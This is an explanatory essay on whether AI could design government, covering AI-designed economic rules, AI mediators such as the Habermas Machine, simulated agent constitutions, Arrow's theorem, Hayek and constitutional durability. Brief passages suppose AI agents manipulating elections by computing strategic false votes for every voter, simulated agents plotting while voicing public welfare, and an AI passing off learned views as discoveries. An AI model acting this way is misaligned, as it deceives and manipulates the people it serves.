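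The AI-designed rule won a majority against its strongest rival, but 45.5% of votes went to the rival, and the researchers chose simple majority as the test. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a majority over a minority if used more generally. They also say that players might have preferred human referees had they known which referees were human, so the votes measure approval of the rule, not of being governed by an AI. They reject the idea that their results support "AI government" and would leave elected people to carry out policy.

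The researchers' choice of rivals also influenced the AI's rule. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later version, HCMD-zero, that removes this influence. It began with a rule that divided the fund at random. People played two games under that rule and voted for the one they preferred, and the AI learned from what made that game more popular. After about seven cycles of new players and new votes, the resulting rule was more popular than strong human-designed rules.

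### A richer group that preferred a simpler rule

In the main successor to Democratic AI, the researchers went back to choosing the objective themselves. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a shared resource that can run out. A manager gives four players flowers from a field of 200, and the players keep some and return the rest. The number returned grows by 40%, but the field can never hold more than 200, and the game ends if it empties. The AI's objective was the total number of flowers the players kept over 40 rounds.

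If the manager gave everyone equal shares, players usually returned too little and the field emptied. If it gave flowers in proportion to what each player had last returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. The field survived to the last round in 60% of those games, but never with all four players still taking part. The AI's rule also cut off players who returned nothing, but only for roughly one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to draw them back in. Players under this rule kept about two and a half times as much as under the proportional rule, and they shared it more equally.

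The AI's rule was hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simple one that imitated it. Their rule shares flowers in proportion to what players return until the field is almost full, and only then moves towards equal shares. With 180 flowers in the field, proportional sharing still has about 90% of the weight. This rule did as well as the AI's and left players more equal. The researchers then retrained the AI on the new data, and it produced a larger total than the simple rule but shared it less equally.

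Players clearly preferred the simple rule, even though the AI's rule was best by the researchers' objective. They found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, thought it encouraged cooperation more, and said they would rather play under it again. They may have preferred it partly because they had read an explanation of how it worked, while players under the AI's rule were told only that the manager aimed to make them all as much money as possible.

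An AI can also write a readable rule directly. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that writes refund rules for taxes like the one in the gym example. On its 65th attempt, the model rediscovered a rule that researchers had published years earlier. It also found a rule with a better average score than the existing hand-made ones. No people took part, so the experiment did not test whether people would like the rules.

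### Statements that groups can endorse

Rules for dividing money are only part of government. People also have to agree on what a proposal should say, which can be very slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and experts took 20 years to work out a fairer formula through public consultation.

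*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator that does part of a human mediator's work in seconds. The researchers named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Groups of about five people in the UK each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then held a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked these, wrote criticisms of the winner and received revised versions. The researchers had trained the system to write statements that the group would endorse as strongly as possible.

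To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups in which one member was trained to mediate and earned a bonus for each of their statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in whether the AI's and the mediators' statements included the minority's view. In other groups, about two-thirds of participants preferred the AI's revised statement to its first attempt.

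The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of British residents, the closest any of these projects came to a field trial with ordinary citizens. Groups discussed nine questions for about 15 minutes each, and their views again moved closer together. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) notes that the assembly left out the stages in which members of a real assembly gather facts and hear experts. The virtual assembly also had no power to change a law, so its members agreed on wording without having to live with a decision.

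The later paper by Tessler and colleagues reports that the system gave majority and minority opinions their proportional weight at first, but gave minority views too much weight after the round of criticism. A designer could correct this by changing how the simulated election counts votes, but that is a political choice most users would never see.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas never meant consensus to be the goal of discussion, and that a machine built to maximise it may work against people's freedom to reason for themselves. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stayed away from a real assembly, its statements could not represent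 them.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write several statements that together represent a group, instead of seeking a single consensus. They point out that voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum could only choose between staying in the European Union and leaving it, even if many would have preferred something in between. A language model can propose options that nobody put on the ballot. In their trial, 100 Americans gave their opinions on abortion policy, and the system had to produce five statements that represented them all.

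With five statements for 100 people, any group of 20 is entitled to one. The system looks for the statement that would best satisfy some group of 20, assigns it to them, and repeats the search among those who remain. Fish and colleagues proved that if one statement could satisfy all 20 members of a group to a certain degree, at least one of them will get a statement that satisfies them at least that much. The guarantee is modest, since the other 19 may do worse, and it holds only if the language model predicts people's opinions correctly and finds the best statements.

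The researchers therefore asked a fresh sample of 100 Americans to judge the five statements. The system matched each person to a statement, and 84 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one felt less than well represented. A 2025 successor with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, uses the newer model GPT-4o and needs only some text about each person and a target length. It reports that writing good statements is still much harder for the model than judging them.

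People still have to read and write a lot in all these systems. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but if two hundred AI representatives endorse a statement, that is only a prediction that the two hundred people they represent would endorse it. Checking the prediction would require asking those people.

### Constitutions for AI agents

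Experimenters can easily test a new constitution on a group of AI agents, but they can't do so on a country. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a society of 17 agents, including ten citizens, four legislators and a prime minister. The agents had traumatic pasts, hidden agendas and fears, such as becoming the authoritarian they had sworn to prevent. Over ten legislative sessions, the society faced a 40% budget shortfall and then a water shortage, with rumours that an official was diverting water to allies.

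The researchers wrote the rules themselves, so the experiment tested institutions on AI agents, not an AI's skill at design. They scored how often the agents' language suggested they were clinging to power, such as by proposing to ban the minority from a debate. With a minimal constitution and open debate, the score was 1.85, and the legislature passed about two policies. A charter instructing officials to put public welfare first and include minorities cut the score to 0.92. Adding an AI mediator cut it to 0.45, and the legislature passed about nine policies.

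These results are weaker than they look. The researchers put the charter into the instructions of the agents who held office, whereas a real constitution can't make a prime minister want to obey its ban on silencing the opposition. The score depended on what agents wrote, so an agent that talked about public welfare while plotting would have scored well. The researchers also ran each version only a few times.

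The results can be much less impressive when AI agents write their own rules. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall describes asking a set of agents with different goals to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing done.

Results also depend on which AI model plays the citizens. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) tested the same rules on seven populations of agents, each running on a different model. Under a rule that let agents vote on who would bear a loss, the fatality rate in the simulation was 8% with GPT-4.1 nano and 76% with GPT-5.1. A designer therefore can't assume that a constitution that works for one kind of agent will work for people. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns against the reverse assumption, that principles from human institutions will work for AI agents. It also points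 out an advantage of such experiments, which is that researchers, unlike historians comparing two countries, can change only the rules and keep the agents and their resources the same.

### From games to states

The experiments with human players are better evidence about government than those with simulated people, but virtual players can be accurate. In the flower game, virtual players that had learned from hundreds of groups playing the same game predicted almost exactly how real groups would behave, even under a rule that the researchers had not yet tried on anyone. Language models without such training can be far off. In one set of choices in *General Social Agents* (2025), people split fairly evenly between two options in most cases, while the AI agents strongly favoured one option nearly every time.

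A state that wants to predict the effects of a new constitution has no records of people living under it. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, because the designer needs good models of people to find a good rule, but needs people living under the rule to build good models. Starting with small changes and collecting new data after each one would help, but less so when behavior shifts suddenly, such as when enough people own telephones that everyone else wants one too. People who know that a designer is learning from them may also change their behavior on purpose, for example by hiding how much they want a gym.

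The stakes in these games were small. Players in the Democratic AI experiment earned at most £8 for about half an hour, and a bad rule cost them a little of that. A bad pension law can leave people poor thirty years later, when the legislators who passed it have retired. A follow-up to the flower game tested a longer period, though still less than an afternoon. Groups played three games in a row, and the AI's rule worked better each time as people got used to it.

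The players could keep their coins, but they had no way to take over the game by bribing the referee, rewriting the rule or stopping the vote. In the flower game they also couldn't talk to each other. Someone in the head player's position in a real country might own a newspaper or fund a party, and could use either to get a more favourable rule. The small simulated economy in which workers elected the planner was closer to real politics in this respect, and there two of the three workers used their control of taxes against the third.

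The procedure used in these experiments could carry over to a state. An AI searches for a rule, researchers turn it into one that people can understand, and the people affected try it and an alternative before they vote. The AI does not need to hold power, and a city could use the procedure to choose between two ways of allocating allotments. It suits rules that a small group can try and then abandon. A new electoral system is harder to test this way, because whoever wins the first election under it may not allow a second vote on the rules. Koster and colleagues suggest beginning where an experiment is safe, for example with queues in an amusement park.

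## What greater intelligence cannot settle

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the options, the players and the objective before the AI started work. The designer of a real government would have to deal with all three, and greater intelligence would help with some of the difficulties more than others. Much of the knowledge a government needs is scattered among people who have never written it down, and a superintelligence could probably gather much of it. Some combinations of features that people want in a voting rule are logically impossible, and a superintelligence could only work around that limit. People also disagree about what government is for, and a superintelligence might not be able to settle that disagreement at all.

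### A majority that goes round in circles

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo own a plot of land behind their building. It could become a garden, a playground or a car park, and they rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Garden | Playground | Car park |
| Ben | Playground | Car park | Garden |
| Cleo | Car park | Garden | Playground |

Suppose three residents, Ana, Ben and Cleo, must choose between building a garden, a playground or a car park. Ana and Cleo prefer the garden to the playground, Ana and Ben prefer the playground to the car park, and Ben and Cleo prefer the car park to the garden. Whatever they build, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785.

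Even a superintelligence that knew all three rankings could not name the option that the majority wants, because no such option exists. Whoever runs the meeting can exploit this by choosing which option to hold back. If the residents vote on the other two first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins.

Other rules have problems too. Every comparison in the table is a two-to-one split, so any rule that treats the residents alike and the options alike, and that compares two options only by how people rank those two, must treat all three comparisons the same way. Choosing the majority's preference each time produces a cycle, and choosing the minority's produces the same cycle in reverse. Such a rule can avoid a cycle only by calling every two-to-one split a tie.

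But suppose Ben moves the garden up to second, and Cleo's ranking becomes garden, car park, playground. The garden and the playground tie, and so do the playground and the car park. A consistent ranking must then put the garden level with the car park, even though all three residents now prefer the garden to the car park.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result while still a graduate student. He looked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the five conditions he wanted it to meet:

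| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have |
| Social ordering | The result is a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no one person whose preferences the group ranking must always follow |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two |

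Arrow's theorem is that when a group of two or more people has at least three options, no rule for combining their rankings meets all five of Arrow's conditions. More computing power wouldn't help find such a rule, because none exists, just as there is no largest prime number. But a designer can give up one of the conditions. Arrow called them "value judgments", and a superintelligence could help people see what they would lose by giving up each one.

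One concession is to stop requiring the rule to work for every possible set of rankings. If the residents are deciding how much to spend on a garden, each may have a favourite amount and like other amounts less the further they are from it. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, and the winner is the median voter's favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that discussion sometimes moves people's preferences towards this pattern. An AI mediator might therefore make cycles rarer, but it couldn't guarantee that people's preferences would fit the pattern.

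Another way out is to have voters grade each option from "excellent" to "terrible", rather than only rank the options, and choose the one with the highest median grade. This method meets versions of all five conditions adapted to grades. But the impossibility returns unless people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. A superintelligence might help by working out how strictly each person grades.

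People can give up one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem and still govern themselves, so the political scientist William Riker went too far when he took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent. But the theorem creates a problem for anyone who promises that an AI will simply do what the people want. Until the AI's designers say which condition they have given up, they haven't said what it will do when people want different things.

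### Reasons to lie

Arrow's theorem holds even if everyone reports their preferences honestly. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a related theorem about dishonest voting, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Suppose a voting rule accepts any set of rankings, always names exactly one winner, gives at least three options some chance of winning and has no dictator. Then, in some situations, a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

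The Borda count, a points system from the eighteenth century, shows how this happens. Suppose the residents add a bicycle shed to their list and give four points to a first choice, three to a second, two to a third and one to a fourth. Ana ranks the garden first and the playground second, while Ben and Cleo do the reverse. All three put the car park third and the shed last. The playground wins by 11 points to the garden's 10. But if Ana pretends to like the playground least, the playground gets only 9 points and the garden wins. When people complained about this kind of voting, Borda reportedly replied that he had meant his scheme for honest people.

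A designer can escape the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by limiting the choice to two options, or by assuming that people's preferences follow a simple pattern. The pivotal tax, for example, assumes that people can put a price on getting their way. A superintelligence might also learn what people want without asking them, and then the theorem would not apply, because it concerns what people report. Arrow's theorem would still apply, because even accurate rankings can produce a cycle when combined.

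Greater intelligence could also make dishonest voting more common. To gain by lying, a voter needs to know how others will vote and work out which false ranking would help. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed that under some voting rules, this calculation can be too hard even for computers in the worst cases. An AI agent with good polling data might still do it in many ordinary elections, and could do it for every voter at once.

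### The knowledge problem

Economists spent much of the twentieth century arguing about whether a central planner could know enough to run an economy. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that unless factories and machines were privately owned, they would have no real market prices, so planners could not tell how best to use them. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything left over until supply matched demand.

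In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that a planner would never have the necessary facts. He accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowing that a particular machine is idle this week, or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics lose such details because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with "the man on the spot", who can learn enough about the rest of the economy from prices. If a tin mine closes, for example, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine use less tin.

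Hayek's main objection was that nobody could collect the right numbers to put into the planner's equations. In 1967 Lange answered that a computer could now solve the equations "in less than a second", but faster arithmetic would not supply those numbers.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) offers a stronger reply, arguing that AI can turn local know-how into data that a central office can use, and can process far more of it than human managers could. Software has already moved some decisions to the centre. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. A superintelligence could go further by talking with every shopkeeper instead of relying on statistics.

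Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also model when central control is worth having. Consider a chain of n cafés whose headquarters can process information about k of them. Local managers work harder when they own their cafés, but headquarters can coordinate the cafés better if it owns them. If local knowledge can't be transferred, the model favours local ownership, as Hayek would expect. If it can, central ownership is better whenever

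λ > (n/k) × (1 + α(n + 1)/(n − 1)).

Here λ is how many times more productive a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could produce without headquarters. With ten cafés, an α of 0.2 and a headquarters that can keep track of only five cafés, λ must be about 2.5 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all ten, a λ of about 1.24 is enough.

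The economist Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that AI can also give local businesses knowledge that only headquarters used to have. A café owner with a good AI could forecast demand as well as headquarters does, and might no longer need headquarters. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of companies supports sweeping conclusions about planned economies. Companies are a poor guide to government in at least one respect, because a café manager can resign much more easily than a citizen can leave a country.

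### Knowledge that comes from acting

Even an AI that could collect everything people know would lack some facts it needed, because nobody knows them yet. Hayek, in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, observes that competition is useful for discovering what nobody knows, and would be wasteful if anyone already knew everything that economists treat as given. A baker finds out whether people on a street will buy rye bread by baking some, and the customers may not know either until they taste it. A superintelligence could make better guesses and run better trials, but someone would still have to bake the bread to find out whether people will buy it.

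People also change their behaviour in response to predictions. Suppose a city's AI predicts that the north car park will be half empty on Saturday and tells every driver, so they all go there and it fills up. A better forecaster would anticipate this and announce a forecast that comes true once drivers have reacted to it. Forecasting accurately is much harder when people gain by defying the forecast. If tax inspectors audit the firms that an AI flags as likely cheats, the cheats will copy the habits of honest firms, and the AI's old records will no longer help to identify them.

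Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns in past data can break down when a government bases policy on them. A superintelligence could quickly learn the new patterns once the policy was in force, so the problem does not make prediction impossible.

Being governed by good predictions might also make people less knowledgeable. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a society in which AI gives people accurate personal advice. As the MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains, people who study their own problems also add to the general knowledge that everyone shares, so if they rely on AI advice and study less, that shared knowledge shrinks. In the model, if people readily cut back on learning and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually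 disappears. People can therefore be better off with moderately accurate advice than with very accurate advice.

This is a theoretical result, and a superintelligence that did its own research could replace some of the lost knowledge. It would have more trouble replacing what people learn by trying things in their own lives. If every baker follows the AI's recipes, nobody finds out what else customers might have liked.

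### Three constitutions

Suppose a superintelligence has overcome all these problems with information. It can predict exactly how well life would go for city dwellers, farmers and islanders, three groups of equal size, under each of three constitutions.

| Constitution | City dwellers | Farmers | Islanders | Sum | Worst-off group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | **21** | 1 | 100 |
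| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | **5** | 180 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 3 | 19 | 3 | **189** |

A utilitarian, who wants the largest total welfare, would choose A. Someone who wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible would choose B. That rule is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, although Rawls measured basic resources and rights, not welfare. Someone who multiplies the groups' scores and picks the highest product, a method associated with the mathematician John Nash, would choose C. Under this method, doubling one group's score is worth as much as doubling any other's.

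The groups agree on the facts, and their preferences don't form a cycle. City dwellers and farmers both rank A first, C second and B third, so they would outvote the islanders and adopt A. But the groups still disagree about how much a gain for one group can make up for a loss to another, and no one can work that out from the forecasts.

The scores also depend on choices about measurement. If researchers counted each point of islander welfare double, all three constitutions would have the same sum, 22. The product would still favour C, because doubling one column doubles every product. But the product depends on where the scale starts. If researchers added 5 to every score, A would have the largest product, 1,350, compared with 1,344 for C.

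Better brain science might help compare one person's happiness with another's, but people would first have to agree that happiness is what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if welfare means getting what one wants, a person content with cheap food might count as equally well off as someone satisfied only by caviar, which is not obviously fair.

A superintelligence could still make the choice easier by ruling out any constitution that is worse for everyone than another. It might also invent a fourth constitution with scores of 10, 10 and 6, which would be at least as good for every group as A, B or C, much as the right charges for the gym left all three residents better off. But once it had found all the improvements that leave no group worse off, any further gain for one group would mean a loss for another.

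### Could an AI discover the right objective?

An optimist might reply that a superintelligence could work out which objective is correct, just as AI systems have worked out new mathematics. Reasoning can narrow the choice. In 1978 Deschamps and Gevers considered rules for societies where people's welfare levels and gains can both be compared, but the welfare scale has no meaningful zero. They showed that a short list of plausible conditions leaves only two kinds of rule. One adds up welfare, and the other puts the worst-off first and uses the next worst-off to break ties. Multiplying people's welfare is ruled out because it requires a meaningful zero.

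Choosing between the remaining two requires another moral premise. The optimist's reply therefore assumes that one such premise is true whatever anyone thinks of it, a view philosophers call moral realism. It also assumes that an AI could find this truth by reasoning or observation. Skill at mathematics is weak evidence that it could. People can check a proof line by line, but someone may reject a moral argument's premise without finding a mistake in the rest of it. An AI trained on human writing might also present views it learned from that writing as a discovery.

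Some philosophers think that moral truth depends on people's own attitudes, for instance on what they would want if they knew all the facts and had thought carefully. On this view, a superintelligence could be very useful, because it might predict what each person would conclude after such reflection. But there would be a single right objective only if everyone reached the same conclusion.

Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, argues that people who reason well from the same information need not agree. In the same public controversy, one person may see a safety risk, another a civil-rights issue and a third an economic opportunity. Takahashi attributes this partly to limits on attention, memory and data, so the argument is weak evidence about what a mind with far fewer limits would conclude. It is a better reason to doubt that people would all accept that mind's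 conclusion.

Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both asked what principles people would choose if they did not know what position in society they would occupy. Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off, which favours constitution B. Harsanyi thought they would maximise average welfare, which favours A, with an average of 7. An AI could calculate the average and the risk exactly, but Rawls and Harsanyi could accept its figures and still disagree about how cautious the choice should be.

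### If people still disagree

Suppose the AI claims that protecting the worst-off is the right objective. Each city dweller would score 4 points less under constitution B than under A, and each islander 4 points more. A city dweller could understand the AI's argument, find no factual error in it and still reject it. The AI's record of accurate forecasts would be a good reason to reconsider but a weaker reason to defer, because people can check a forecast against what happens, but they can't check a claim about the best objective that way.

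Some objectives are still better than others. Nobody has a sensible reason to prefer a constitution that is worse for all three groups. Where reasonable disagreement remains, an AI could help most by showing which constitution each objective favours and how firmly. For example, a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, might raise each score to a power between 0 and 1 before adding them up. C comes out ahead if the power is 0.5, but A does if it is 0.6. People who had agreed on prioritarianism could then see that they still had an important choice to make about how much extra weight to give.

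People who disagree about the objective might instead compromise on Constitution C, which is second-best by the sum, second-best for the worst-off group and best by the product. But a general rule for combining objectives may not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers have applied Arrow's framework to criteria in place of voters, where the same impossibility can arise. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that it does not arise for moral criteria, because a criterion's ranking is fixed while a voter's can change, so the rule has fewer cases to handle. If Hurley is right, a consistent way of combining the objectives may exist, but people would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

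## Whether a government can be judged before it governs

The scores for constitutions A, B and C were forecasts, because nobody had lived under any of them. A critic who thinks a government is only what it does would say that such forecasts give a constitution no value of its own. People argued about this long before anyone proposed having an AI write constitutions.

### Pope and Hume

In the 1730s the poet Alexander Pope wrote, "For forms of government let fools contest, / Whate'er is best administer'd is best." If Pope was right, honest and competent officials will govern a country well under any constitution, and a superintelligence would be more useful for picking officials than for designing institutions.

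The philosopher Hume quotes the couplet in *That Politics May Be Reduced to a Science* and disagrees with it. He accepts that how well an absolute monarchy governs depends on the monarch. France was miserable under Henry III and recovered under Henry IV, although its form of government had not changed. But a free government has checks meant to give even bad people a reason to act for the public good, and Hume thinks these checks work when they are well designed.

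Hume says the effects of a form of government are sometimes almost as certain as mathematics. His example is the Roman republic, whose fall he explains without relying on the character of any particular Roman. Citizens voted on laws in person, and neither the nobles nor the consuls had a veto. As Rome expanded, many citizens came to live far from the capital, so city residents carried almost every vote. Politicians courted them with free grain and bribes, and the disorder grew until rule by emperors was the best that Romans could hope for.

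Hume's best evidence comes from Genoa, where the same citizens ran two institutions. The republic was full of sedition, but they managed the Bank of St George with integrity for generations. The bank began when Genoa, unable to repay its war debts, gave its creditors the customs revenue, and they set up a council to manage it. Hume credits the bank's rules for the difference. He may be right, but the creditors also shared an interest in getting their money back, while the city's factions were fighting over who would rule.

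Hume partly agrees with the critic, because he thinks a constitution is good only to the extent that it remedies bad administration. The enemies of Robert Walpole, Britain's chief minister for about twenty years, called him wicked and the constitution excellent. Hume replied that an excellent constitution would not have let a wicked minister govern for so long. He judges a constitution by what it leads officials to do, but he thinks we can often predict that.

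Hume's own forecasts were not always good. He thought that electing a powerful head of state would lead to civil war at nearly every vacancy, because the prize was so great. Many republics now elect a president every few years without fighting. Losers accept defeat partly because short terms make the prize smaller, and partly because they expect the winners to do the same if they lose next time, which Hume's forecast left out.

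### Beer's maxim

The management consultant Stafford Beer coined a slogan for the critic's view, "the purpose of a system is what it does". Beer (2002), in *What is cybernetics?*, calls this a "basic dictum" and a better starting point than good intentions. His earlier example was a car company that was slow to move spare parts between repair shops. The company may have been trying to reduce the money tied up in stock, but to Beer, who was waiting for his car, it was a system for not supplying spare parts. The maxim is a useful reply to officials who defend a failing programme by repeating what it is meant to do.

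The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the maxim is usually misleading. New York's buses emit a lot of carbon dioxide, but that is a side effect of carrying passengers. *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (Alexander, 2025) adds the example of Iran's intelligence service, which keeps failing to stop Israeli agents from infiltrating the country's nuclear programme. Anyone who knows the service is trying to stop them can predict that it will question staff and intercept messages. Alexander accepts the weaker claim that when a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it has a hidden purpose.

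We care about what a system would do in situations that have not yet come up, so a critic who drops the word "purpose" and counts only effects leaves something out. If a town has had no fires this year, its fire brigade has not put any out, but an inspector can still check the hoses and watch a drill. Many parts of a constitution can likewise go unused, such as a procedure for removing a president who has gone mad. But a draft constitution is much harder to inspect than a fire brigade, because it has no officials yet whose work can be watched.

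### One text, two governments

Whether people follow a rule often depends on what they expect others to do. Game theorists call a pattern of behaviour an equilibrium if nobody can do better by being the only one to change.

Suppose a new constitution sets up a court to settle disputes between two party leaders. Each leader must decide whether to obey rulings that go against their party. If both obey, they settle their disputes peacefully and each gets a payoff of 3. If both defy the court, they fight over everything and get 1 each. If only one obeys, the defier gets 2 and the obeyer gets nothing. In the table, the first leader's payoff comes first.

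| | Second leader obeys | Second leader defies |
|---|---|---|
| **First leader obeys** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **First leader defies** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both leaders obey, neither wants to switch, because defying alone would cut a leader's payoff from 3 to 2. If both defy, again neither wants to switch, because obeying alone would cut it from 1 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, although everyone would prefer the first.

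Suppose a leader thinks the other will obey with probability p. Obeying is worth 3p on average, and defying is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Obeying is better only if p is more than 50%. At 60%, for example, obeying is worth 1.8 and defying is worth 1.6. At 40%, obeying is worth 1.2 and defying is worth 1.4.

Two countries could therefore adopt this constitution word for word and end up with different governments, one with a working court and the other with judges whom everybody ignores. The leaders could be equally honest and competent in both countries and differ only in what they expected of each other, so Pope's explanation would fail too.

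Design still matters. Suppose the constitution also lets banks freeze a defiant party's funds, which cuts the payoff for defying alone from 2 to 1. Defying is then worth 1 whatever the other leader does, and obeying is better whenever p is above one third. The court can therefore succeed in a more suspicious country. But if both leaders already defy it, neither has a reason to start obeying.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, use similar reasoning to explain how a constitution can restrain a president. Citizens do best if they resist an abuse of power together and worst if they resist alone, so each keeps quiet unless others seem likely to join in. A written constitution helps by defining what counts as an abuse. With a two-term limit, for example, everyone knows when to protest. Elkins and colleagues call this situation a prisoner's dilemma,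 but the payoffs they describe are closer to those in the court game. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each citizen would do better by keeping quiet even if everyone else resisted, so agreeing on what counts as an abuse would not be enough to make them resist.

### What happens to copied laws

Countries often copy each other's laws, so researchers can see how similar texts work in different places. Gold and Morin (2014) suggest that such borrowing has been common throughout history, although the philosopher Montesquieu thought it would be a great coincidence if one nation's laws suited another. Parts of the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi reached Roman law by way of Persia and Greece. European codes that drew on Roman law later became models for Peru, Egypt and Japan, though a country can adopt a law without making it work.

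In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard studied 49 countries. Ten had developed their own legal systems, and the other 39 had taken theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century. The researchers classed 28 of the 39 as unreceptive, meaning that they had not adapted the foreign law to local conditions and their people did not already know its basic principles. The researchers compared how well each country's legal institutions worked between 1980 and 1995, using ratings of courts, corruption, respect for contracts and similar matters.

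The groups had similar laws, with no significant difference in 19 of 22 comparisons of shareholders' and creditors' rights. But legal institutions worked worse in the unreceptive countries, by about 0.7 standard deviations after adjusting for the type of law they had copied and for membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. With ratings from 1997–98, the gap was 0.87. Countries that had adapted the foreign law or already knew it did about as well as those that had developed their own.

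Colombia, for example, copied Spain's 1829 commercial code almost blindly. It dropped the requirement that the state approve new corporations, apparently without considering the effects, then restored it at the end of the century by copying Chile, after most other countries had relaxed theirs. Japan was much more careful. Its courts introduced Western law gradually from the 1870s, and its drafters started from French law, switched mainly to German law and left room for local custom.

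Berkowitz and colleagues estimate that if Colombia had been receptive, its income per person in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400. That estimate is far too precise for a correlation across 49 countries. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21, so the effect of copying is hard to separate from other differences between rich and poor countries. The researchers also counted Australia and Canada as receptive because settlers brought English law, but the settlers brought much else that could have helped the courts work.

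Some of the classifications are debatable as well, although the results barely changed when the researchers moved the United States, Norway and Finland to the receptive group. The legal scholar Bakardjieva Engelbrekt questions how well real legal systems fit such categories, and contrasts static and dynamic views of borrowing. The way a country borrows can change over time. Mexico copied Spain's commercial code in 1854, but twenty years later it wrote a civil code that drew on several sources and on its own legal practice. The study is good evidence that sound laws on paper are not enough, but weaker evidence of how much a poor fit harms a country.

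### How long constitutions last

Elkins and colleagues counted 792 new constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. The researchers estimate that more than half of all constitutions last less than twenty years. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) reports that only 14 of more than 900 constitutions have lasted 100 years.

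A country can change its constitution without changing its government much, or change its government without changing its constitution. The Dominican Republic has written 29 constitutions since 1844, and was authoritarian for most of that time. Colombia went through several changes of regime under a single constitution. The text can also be a poor guide to who holds power. Ginsburg and Melton scored constitutions on whether they give the executive each of seven lawmaking powers, such as issuing decrees and dissolving the legislature. By this measure, the president of the United States is one of the weakest executives in the world.

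*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) found that constitutions tend to last longer if many people take part in making them and if they are detailed and fairly easy to amend. Norway's constitution of 1814 has survived partly because Norwegians have amended it so often. Scholars count 316 amendments, made in 67 different years, which helped turn a monarchy into a parliamentary democracy and gradually gave all adults the vote. Brazil's constitution of 1934 lasted only three years. It would have barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and wrote another. The study concludes that a constitution's lifespan depends partly on its design and partly on conditions that its drafters cannot control.

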